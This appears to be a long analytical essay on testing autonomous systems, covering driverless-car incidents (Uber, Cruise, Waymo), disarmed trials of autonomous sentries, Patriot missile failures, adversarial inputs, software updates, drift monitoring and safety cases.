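| Supervised use | Software, with a trained person ready to take over | Near-misses fit the prediction, and supervisors pass surprise checks of their attention | A hazard that both software and supervisor miss stops the trial |
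| Limited unsupervised use | Software, in a few cars on slow streets in good weather | Crashes and near-misses stay within limits set beforehand | A repeated dangerous error brings back the supervisors |
| Wider use | Software, with more cars or one new type of road at a time | The same limits, for each new type of road | The company withdraws the cars from the roads where the error occurs |

Silent running is the safest way to expose software to real streets, but it can't show what would have happened if the software had been in control. If the software would have turned left but the driver goes straight, engineers have to simulate what would have followed the left turn or wait for supervised use.

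Field testing can show that a system needs its supervisors back much sooner than it can show that the system is ready for the next stage. Suppose a company predicts that its cars will wrongly enter one in every 10,000 closed roads they come to. Confirming this would take 30,000 closures without a mistake. But if the prediction is right, the chance of two or more mistakes in the first 2,000 closures is under 2%, so a second mistake that early is a good reason to bring back the supervisors. The company should write this rule down before the stage begins, because managers with paying customers will be tempted to dismiss the second mistake.

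### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in supervised use, with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

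The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about three seconds. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. A rough calculation suggests that hard braking at that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 25. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

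Uber's self-driving software could recognise a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Streetsblog USA (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Testers could have discovered this in an afternoon by pushing a bicycle across a closed track. A simulation could also have revealed it, but engineers who left jaywalkers out of the design might well have left them out of the simulator.

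Silent running would probably have exposed the omission, because the car was on a fixed 11.2-mile test loop and pedestrians were clearly not rare on part of it. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of the same road, on a stretch with no sidewalk. A musical event nearby probably raised the numbers.

The investigators expected software under development to fail, so they focused on the safeguards that should have protected people when it did. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash. Uber relied on operators to supervise the software but rarely reviewed the video that could show whether they were watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator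 would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review commissioned for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and after side impacts the taxi was supposed to clear the lane.

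The first impact would have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the dragging came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. Engineers had tested pulling over as a response to trouble, but not whether the car could tell when pulling over was dangerous. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault. Field tests are poor at finding such rare events, but engineers can stage some of them. In this case, a track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the fault.

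California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Staged release depends on honest reporting, because a regulator cannot apply a fall-back rule to an event it doesn't know about. Regulators should therefore receive the full sensor record of any serious crash automatically, so that the company cannot choose what to show.

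### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its own account of the first problems is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarised the later ones:

| Date | What happened |
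|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, cars passed signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 16 June | Waymo began installing new software |
| 25 June | It began returning cars to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
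| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

On 9 November, the three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another car then appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department's order will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) says the order covers testing without a driver as well as passenger service. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that the company planned to continue testing with trained specialists, so freeway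 driving has returned to the supervised stage.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents. This is weak reassurance, because 11 entries without an injury rule out only a chance of injury above about 24% per entry. The department was right to act before anyone was hurt, because a car that drives at speed into a lane where people are working has already made the error that could kill them, and whether it does depends mostly on where they are standing.

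Road closures are common and often planned in advance, so supervised driving before November 2025 should have included a great many, in different cities and with different signs and cones. It is harder to say what Waymo should have required after the first fix. Its July filing lists the wrongful entries but not the number of closures that cars handled correctly, so error rates before and after the fix can't be compared. A large supervised fleet could have measured the error rate fairly quickly. If 100 cars each passed three closures a night, they would meet 2,700 in nine nights, and handling all of them correctly would be enough to rule out an error rate above about one in 900. The closures would have to be at many sites, because cars running the same software tend to repeat the same mistake in the same place, as the seven did on 18 May.

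A fall-back rule of two entries into closed lanes would have taken the cars off freeways by 6 November at the latest, before the entries near Burlingame. The drawback of withdrawing them is that some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and Waymo's cars have a much better injury record than human drivers on city streets. But that record excludes freeways, so it cannot show that the withdrawal made anyone less safe. By 30 November, Waymo's only fix for the closed-lane problem was still to keep its cars off freeways.

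A simple track test would have caught Uber's fault. Catching Cruise's required staging a rare event, and catching Waymo's required many real closures and a stricter trial after the repair. Only Waymo's fault led to a withdrawal before it had hurt anyone.

### Bystanders who never agreed to the test

Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's trial, and nobody could have asked everyone who might cross the road. Medical researchers can usually get consent from each patient, but a test car passes thousands of people a day. Construction workers on a freeway cannot avoid the cars either, and the cones that Waymo's cars drove between were there to protect the workers.

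Developers can limit the danger of a field test even when they do not know how safe the software is. American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles. A test car ten times as dangerous would be expected to kill about 0.1 people over a million miles, and 0.01 over 100,000. A permit that caps the mileage therefore caps the expected harm, as long as officials can put a plausible upper limit on the danger per mile. A second operator and an independent braking system reduce the expected harm further without relying on the software under test.

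Someone who does not profit from the trial should also approve it on the public's behalf. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars in 2018. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit. It also wanted the federal regulator to require safety self-assessments, which were voluntary, and to evaluate them. California's permit system let the state act two days after the Burlingame entries.

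Permits can delay useful machines, but the protections missing in Tempe would have taken little time to add. Such protections also have to cover people who break the rules. The investigators found that Herzberg had crossed illegally, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and listed this among the factors in the crash. People often cross roads illegally or drunk, so a car should be safe around people who do so before it is allowed on public streets.

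### Trying a weapon with its trigger disabled

An army can test an autonomous sentry at a real fence, with its cameras and software running, without letting it fire. Unlike testing a driverless car on public roads, arming the sentry to find out how often it kills shepherds would be unethical. Technicians physically remove the ammunition or firing mechanism, because a software lock could fail like any other software. Riflemen guard the fence as usual. Whenever the sentry would have fired, it records the image, the score and the time.

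In this kind of trial, the sentry records when it would fire but cannot shoot, while riflemen guard the same fence. The record shows how often it would fire at harmless people who don't know it is being tested, including running children and shepherds with sticks. Soldiers can send role-players towards the fence to measure how many attackers the sentry would let through. A supervising crew can try to cancel wrongful decisions to fire before the moment the sentry would shoot, which tests whether the crew can act fast enough. Testers also count the harmless people the riflemen let pass, so an army can compare the soldiers and the machine on the same encounters.

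Firing changes how people behave, and a disarmed trial doesn't capture that change. Suppose the sentry with the ordinary camera and a threshold of 3 wrongly shoots one person in a group of 21, and the other 20 run. If running raises their average score from 0 to 2, the sentry fires at about 16% of them, or about three more people. The disarmed trial would record one wrongful shot where the armed sentry would have fired about four. Testers can partly correct for this by having volunteers run when they hear a blank shot.

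A field trial with a disarmed gun cannot measure aim, ricochets or harm to people standing near a target, but live firing at dummies on a range can. Crews are harder to assess, because soldiers who know the gun is harmless may watch it less closely than a loaded one, or lower its firing threshold with less thought. Villagers who have learned the gun never fires may walk closer to it than they would to an armed one. The trial also cannot show how real attackers would behave, since they have no reason to reveal their methods when the gun cannot shoot.

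If the disarmed trial goes well, the army can arm a few sentries on ground without civilians and require a soldier to approve each shot. It can remove that requirement later, and move sentries near a village last. After one wrongful engagement, the army should disarm every sentry with the same software until investigators know the cause. It can test a drone in similar steps by having it search an area, choose a target and break off before it dives, although such a trial would not test the dive.

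### Mission tests and growth curves

The Department of Defense's guidebook for testing autonomous systems recommends mission-based testing, in which a machine carries out a realistic mission alongside crewed and uncrewed equipment while facing several threats at once. Planners should decide early how units will use the machine, so that designers and testers work towards the same missions. An autonomous sentry, for example, might have to guard a fence while a friendly patrol returns, a drone flies overhead and the radio fails. Even if the sentry can handle each event separately, the combination can cause problems.

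The guidebook acknowledges that these tests are expensive and slow to organise, that units may not yet know how they will use new technology, and that testers cannot fully reproduce every threat. Most would count as exercises rather than field tests, because everyone on the range is supposed to be there. They are a good way to see how a machine works with soldiers but reveal little about how it responds to strangers, so they complement a trial of the disarmed machine at a real fence.

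The guidebook also recommends growth curves, which plot failures over time to show how fast a machine is improving and when it might be good enough. Testers can plot major failures, minor failures, losses of control or wrong decisions. In one widely used curve, the Crow-AMSAA model, the total number of failures after t encounters is

total failures = a × tᵇ

If b is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. The current error rate is b × total failures ÷ t.

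A disarmed sentry might make 20 wrongful decisions in its first 1,000 encounters and 63 in its first 10,000, while engineers fix faults along the way. These figures give a b of about 0.5 and a current error rate of about one in 320. If the trend continued, the sentry would reach an error rate of one in 10,000 after about 10 million encounters, which would take the army's 125 sentries a century. The army can conclude from the curve that fixing faults one at a time will not be enough, and that it needs a better camera or an easier task.

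The curve is much less reliable as a forecast. With only 63 failures, b could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62, so success could come after 2 million encounters or more than 150 million. The guidebook warns against choosing the wrong curve or estimating it badly, and adds that most such models ignore changes in the environment. Growth curves can help managers schedule the final test but cannot replace it.

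Testing in repeated rounds also depends on how the Pentagon buys weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not require early involvement of testers, repeated testing or regular feedback from users. Of the auditors' 13 recommendations, the department accepted seven and partly accepted five, and the navy rejected one on user feedback. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its main testing policies by the end of the year, and the army planned to revise its own by the end of 2027.

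### What driverless cars can teach weapons testers

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects weapons that use AI to fail in many of the same ways as self-driving cars. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), she lists false detections, poor handling of uncertainty, bad planning and hidden faults that emerge only in unusual conditions. She argues that real-world testing is essential for finding these faults, and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test methods, and she prefers strict testing to an outright ban.

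The road cases mostly support her. Waymo had far more experience of driving than any weapon maker is likely to have of combat, and its cars still misread cones. But the Cruise collision shows that real-world driving can also fail to reveal a dangerous fault, so weapons testers need both trials among people they do not control and ranges where they can stage rare events.

Cars are a less encouraging comparison for what happens after release. Waymo's cars carried the public on freeways for about five months before the first incident in its recall filing, and the company could stop the whole fleet when the errors returned. An autonomous sentry at a quiet fence might meet fewer people in five months than a taxi passes in a day, and its first recorded error could kill someone.

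## When opponents, settings or software change

Every test result describes one version of a machine, in one setting, among the people and objects it encountered there. The result is no longer valid once any of these changes enough to affect the machine's errors, however recent the test. Results for a factory arm that does the same job behind the same barrier can stay valid for years. But if an army moves an autonomous sentry from a desert fence to the edge of a market town, most of its test record no longer applies. A software update can have the same effect even if the sentry stays in place.

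### Two aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot, an American air defence system, has faced several such changes. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

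Early on 23 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer checked an object's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending jet fitted them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

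The Tornado did not answer the query, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as the aircraft's path changed. American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

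Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone readied them. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired. The interceptor found no missile and apparently locked on to the F/A-18 instead. Because of the precaution adopted after the first accident, the order to ready the launchers had also allowed the system to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

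The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different official account. Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile, the others' reports made each more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The two accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire, but both start with a false detection. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* says an army history of the war suggested electronic interference might have contributed. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, said that batteries placed close together may have picked up each other's radar signals. If so, agreement between two batteries was poor evidence of a real missile.

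### Four thousand friendly flights for each missile

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an object on a missile's path would almost certainly be hostile. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the largely automatic design a poor match for these conditions.

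The share of Patriot engagements that hit friends depends heavily on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friends. In a hypothetical war with 4,100 friendly flights and 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate per flight would mean 0.2 friendly aircraft shot down on average, and only about one engagement in 4,500 would hit a friend. The Patriot would look about 800 times more discriminating in the second war, even though the system had not changed.

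The board also estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so roughly one observation in a million, or fewer, led to a shootdown. That rate is about as low as the one the army's 125 sentries would have to meet, yet three airmen still died. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that even very unlikely failures become almost inevitable with enough exposure.

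The change of setting is only part of the explanation, because earlier tests had revealed the faults. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many exercises. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports that false missile tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion.

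The army trusted the Patriot partly because it seemed to have worked against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. But a congressional panel had concluded in 1992 that the system had shot down at most four of 47 Scuds. So the army gave too much weight to a doubtful record against missiles and too little to reliable tests that involved aircraft.

### What the operators could do

Operators could hold fire or abort an interceptor in flight, but they needed a reason to doubt the screen. An operator who sees only what the computer displays has little chance of catching its mistakes. Scharre describes a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, who had a reason for doubt in 1983. His computer reported five American nuclear missiles, and he judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered a false warning from the satellites.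 The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not see the wider picture of the airspace, so they had no comparable outside knowledge.

After the second shootdown, the air force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but, in Hawley's view, effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, better displays and different training. Britain's air force commander wanted every aircraft to test its friend-or-foe system after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every way that system could fail.

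Scharre wrote in 2016 that the army had corrected the problems. A year later Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. His account is more convincing because he has long experience with the system. He also doubts that more operator control would fully solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute.

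### Opponents who choose what the machine sees

An enemy looks for a machine's weaknesses and chooses inputs to exploit them. An average error rate describes how the machine performs on inputs that arrive by chance, such as those from weather or air traffic, so it is a poor guide to performance against an enemy.

Suppose an autonomous sentry overlooks anyone who wears a certain pattern, which one attacker in 10,000 wears by chance. In ordinary trials, the pattern causes the sentry to miss one attacker in 10,000. If an enemy discovers this and gives eight soldiers coats with the pattern, the sentry misses all eight. If a different pattern makes the sentry fire, an enemy could give villagers coats with that pattern to cause a massacre and blame the army.

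Let p be the error rate for ordinary encounters, a the share of encounters that an opponent controls, and q the chance that the opponent's trick works. The overall error rate is

(1 − a) × p + a × q

If a sentry errs once in 10,000 encounters during trials, but opponents in the field use a trick that always fools it in 1% of encounters, it will err about 1% of the time, a hundred times more often than in the trials. Reducing the trial error rate to one in a million would still leave the field rate at about 1%. The opponent's success depends on the worst error it can trigger, which engineers may not remove even if they spend years lowering the average error rate.

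A low average error rate makes the worst error only slightly harder to find. An opponent who has captured a sentry and shows its software one new picture a second would need about three hours, on average, to find an error that affects one picture in 10,000. For one in a million, the search would take about 12 days. Someone who can read the network's learned numbers doesn't have to search at random, because they can calculate which changes to a picture will mislead it. Researchers design such changes as printed patterns called adversarial patches. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), for example, concerns patches against software that spots vehicles from the air.

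Soldiers can find a system's weaknesses without any mathematics. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system for detecting people. Eight Marines spent six days helping to train it, according to Futurism, and were then asked to approach it undetected. Hauptman's *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) reports that they needed only a day to work out how. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a tree. According to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, the system detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

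If the system had missed one walking person in ten, and the Marines had been as easy to spot as walkers, it would have had a one in 100 million chance of missing all eight. The trial does not show how often an attacker would beat a finished weapon, because the system was experimental and the opponents knew it well. But real attackers can watch a sentry for months, and they have stronger reasons to succeed.

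The Switchblade drone underperformed in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Jamming also gives an army a reason to let software choose targets, because a drone that needs an operator's approval has to abandon its attack when it loses its link. Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U drone can choose its own targets. An opponent can therefore push an army into using a mode that it has tested less.

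Testers can prepare by paying a team to defeat the machine. A successful trick proves that a weakness exists, and testers can then measure how often the trick works. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the team did not choose its tricks at random from everything an enemy might try. Testers can report only how much effort failed, for example that six skilled people with a copy of the software found nothing in two months. That is useful to a commander who expects to leave a sentry in place for a week, but much less useful if the sentry will stay there for five years.

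### What survives a software update

Engineers will want to fix any weakness such a team finds, and each fix changes the machine that was tested in earlier trials. Suppose the army updates its 125 sentries every week. Together they meet about 1,900 harmless people between updates, so a week without a wrongful engagement rules out only error rates above about one in 640. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes 30 years with unchanged software, so the army could never do it if each update cancelled all earlier evidence.

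Trials of the gun's aim remain valid if the update leaves the gun and its controls alone. What the army has learned about the setting, such as how often fog comes down and how many shepherds pass, also remains valid. But the record of the old software's decisions no longer applies directly. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a changed line affects and concentrate on those, but retraining a neural network can alter millions of numbers at once. A fix for how the software handles shepherds with long sticks might make it worse at recognising children.

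Engineers can look for such side effects much faster with recordings. If the army has kept pictures from 30,000 encounters with harmless people, they can run the new software on all of them in under an hour. If it makes the same decision as the old software every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the two versions differ in fewer than one in 10,000 such encounters, and so that the new error rate is at most one in 10,000 higher than the old one. To show that an update adds no more than one error in a million, the army would need 3 million recorded encounters. If the versions disagree on some pictures, people can examine just those and decide which version was right.

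Test recordings become less informative with repeated use. Suppose engineers test 20 versions, each with an error rate right at the tolerable limit and therefore a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes by luck. Engineers who can see which pictures caused failures may also correct those cases without improving anything else. Testers should therefore keep some recordings that developers never see, and add new ones regularly.

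Even a secret collection of recordings contains only what past cameras captured. It can't show how people would have reacted to a different decision, and it loses much of its value if the update comes with a new camera. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for retesting after changes, but replaying familiar cases is not enough. Problems with the Patriot upgrades appeared when events did not go as planned, so a retest needs new situations as well as old recordings.

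### Watching for drift

A machine's performance can also change without an update. Engineers call gradual change of this kind drift. Dust may collect on a lens, or villagers may put on winter coats that the software has rarely encountered. A Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War is an unusually clear example because the error grew by the hour.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces it to the computer's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in tracking. The loss grew the longer the system ran, and it shifted the area of sky in which the radar looked for an incoming missile:

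| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

The designers of the Patriot missile system expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, which would have kept an error in its radar tracking small. The error grew the longer the system ran, and after about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed put and ran for days. On 25 February 1991, one that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers.

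Israeli crews had already found the drift because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but didn't use them for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. Armies should therefore test monitoring equipment along with the weapon before a war, so that commanders don't have the same reason to leave it off.

Monitoring works best when it tracks something more common than the error itself. For example, the sentry with the ordinary camera and a firing threshold of 4.75 shoots one harmless person in a million. If dust raises harmless people's average score from 0 to 0.2, the error rate rises to about 2.7 in a million. At 100,000 encounters a year, the army would wait nearly four years, on average, for the first wrongful shot. It could notice the change much sooner by tracking the average score. The sentries score about 274 people a day, and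 chance moves the daily average by only about 0.06. An alarm that goes off when the average moves by three times that amount would have a 62% chance of detecting the change on the first day and an 86% chance by the second. It would give a false alarm about once a year.

Real scores also vary with weather and season, so the army would have to compare each day's scores with those from similar days. An average misses rare changes, such as a few villagers starting to carry a new tool that looks like a rifle, so someone should regularly review the highest-scoring pictures and any that look unlike the training data. The army also needs to plan its response to an alarm, such as returning the sentries to a soldier's control until engineers know the cause.

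### Whether fast updates make machines safer

Some engineers would object that all this retesting keeps faulty software in use for longer. The best evidence for their view comes from *Machine Failing* (2024), which argues that the American military usually buys software in a fixed sequence from requirements to deployment, so operators discover problems after they have become slow and expensive to fix. It partly blames this process for the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and recommends revising software frequently with early feedback from users.

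*Machine Failing*'s favourable example of continuous updating is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, an air force team produced several fixes within 12 hours, and still tested each one in a separate copy of the system before using it. The paper acknowledges that this was a single mission with less at stake than its other cases, and that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

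Skipping tests would have gained little at Dhahran, even though the corrected software arrived only a day after the attack. Engineers received the Israeli data on 11 February and released the fix on the 16th, but getting it to Dhahran in wartime took the next ten days. Crews could also have reset the clock without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. On 21 February they were sent a message that very long run times could throw off the radar's tracking and that a software change was on its way, but it gave no time limit. The Israeli data could have provided one, and an order to restart every eight hours would probably have kept the battery working.

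Whether to retest an update before releasing it depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a known fault in the sentries kills one person every ten weeks and a full retest of the fix takes four weeks, so waiting leads to 0.4 deaths on average. If the untested update has a 5% chance of adding a fault that kills one person a week for six weeks before anyone stops it, releasing it immediately leads to 0.3 deaths on average, so the army should release it. If the chance is 10%, the average rises to 0.6 deaths and the army should test first, provided the test would catch the new fault. If the army can disarm the sentries in the meantime without putting anyone else in danger, waiting does almost no harm, and even a small chance of a new fault justifies the test.

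The small risk in each update also adds up. If each update has a one-in-200 chance of introducing a dangerous fault that retesting misses, weekly updates give a 23% chance of at least one within a year, compared with 6% for monthly updates. One argument for frequent updates is that smaller changes are less risky and easier to undo. This is often true of conventional software, but even a little retraining can have effects that nobody predicted.

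How much proof a change needs depends more on its kind than on its size. A temporary order that stops sentries firing in fog can go out within hours, because it cannot make them shoot anyone they would not otherwise have shot, though soldiers may have to take over the watch. An update that lets them fire in a new situation should wait for a full trial. For changes in between, the army can run the new software on every sentry while the old version still controls the gun, which gives about 1,900 comparisons a week. It can then switch ten of the 125 sentries to the new version before the rest, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

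## What can add to testing when testing is not enough

Careful retesting keeps a safety record valid, but the army's sentries would still need 30 years to show by testing alone that they shoot at most one harmless person in a million. Anyone who wants to field them sooner has to supplement the tests with something else, such as a safer design, tighter limits on use or a person who can intervene. Engineers usually bring the evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

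### How a safety case fits together

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), safety engineers at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety cases for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their format has three main parts. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the robot never shocks anyone wearing a staff badge". Evidence is a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. A claim that engineers assert without support is an assumption.

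Engineers who use the templates also list their doubts, which logicians call defeaters. Some doubts suggest that a claim is false, such as a report that the robot once shocked someone wearing a badge. Others suggest only that the evidence is weak, for instance because every volunteer in the trial wore the badge in the same place. Engineers can answer a doubt with more evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim.

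The security robot makes a short example. Suppose it meets about five members of staff per shift, and the owner will tolerate one wrongful shock in 100,000 of these encounters. Testing for that directly would take 300,000 encounters, or more than 160 years for one robot. The engineers therefore add a radio reader that locks the stun device whenever it detects a staff badge, and write this case:

| Part of the case | Content |
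|---|---|
| Main claim | The robot shocks staff at most once in 100,000 encounters |
| Claim about the camera | It mistakes staff for intruders at most once in 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence | 3,700 encounters with the stun device removed and no such mistake |
| Claim about the reader | It misses a badge at most once in 100 encounters |
| Evidence | 370 encounters with no badge missed |
| Argument | A shock requires both failures, and 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 |
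| Doubt | Both failures may have the same cause |

The trials are slightly longer than the rule of three requires because both claims have to be true. Showing each with 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence in both together. About 4,000 encounters seem to be enough to show what would otherwise take 300,000.

The saving depends on the doubt in the last row. On wet nights some staff wear heavy coats, which cover their badges and hide their shape. Suppose one encounter in 500 involves a coat, and that with a coat the camera errs one time in ten and the reader misses the badge half the time. Coats then cause one camera mistake in 5,000 encounters and one missed badge in 1,000. Both smaller claims can still be true, and the chance that coats cause no failure in either trial is about one in three. But coats lead to one shock in 10,000 encounters, which is ten times the tolerable rate.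 The owner could make staff wear badges outside their coats, and the engineers could then run a trial with volunteers in coats.

Writing the case exposed the weak point but added no evidence about the robot. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine confidence across a whole case is still a research topic, and that in many situations engineers simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter. They were writing about transport vehicles and surveillance drones with only passive defences, for which safety and the mission rarely conflict. A robot that did nothing would satisfy every claim in the table, so a case for an armed machine needs further claims about failing to act.

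### The Nimrod inquiry

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so the document may just rationalise a decision they have already made. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

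In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. A passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* explains that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the task became a tick-box exercise.

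The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and it did not reject safety cases in general. The usual reply to critics of safety cases is independent review. Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's decision to create an independent military airworthiness authority and adopt a new approach to safety cases. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations.

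Hiring an outside reviewer is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A reviewer also needs the raw data and the power to withhold approval, and shouldn't depend on the safety case's author for the next contract. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. Someone writing one for the warehouse robot would have a good reason to look for problems such as coats.

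### Backup channels

The robot's camera and badge reader are two channels, meaning separate ways of preventing the same error. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

ρ × p + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For small p, it is close to the share of one channel's failures that the other has too. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses give these results:

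| Correlation | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in 9,900 |
| 0.25 | Once in 4,000 |
| 0.6 | Once in 1,700 |

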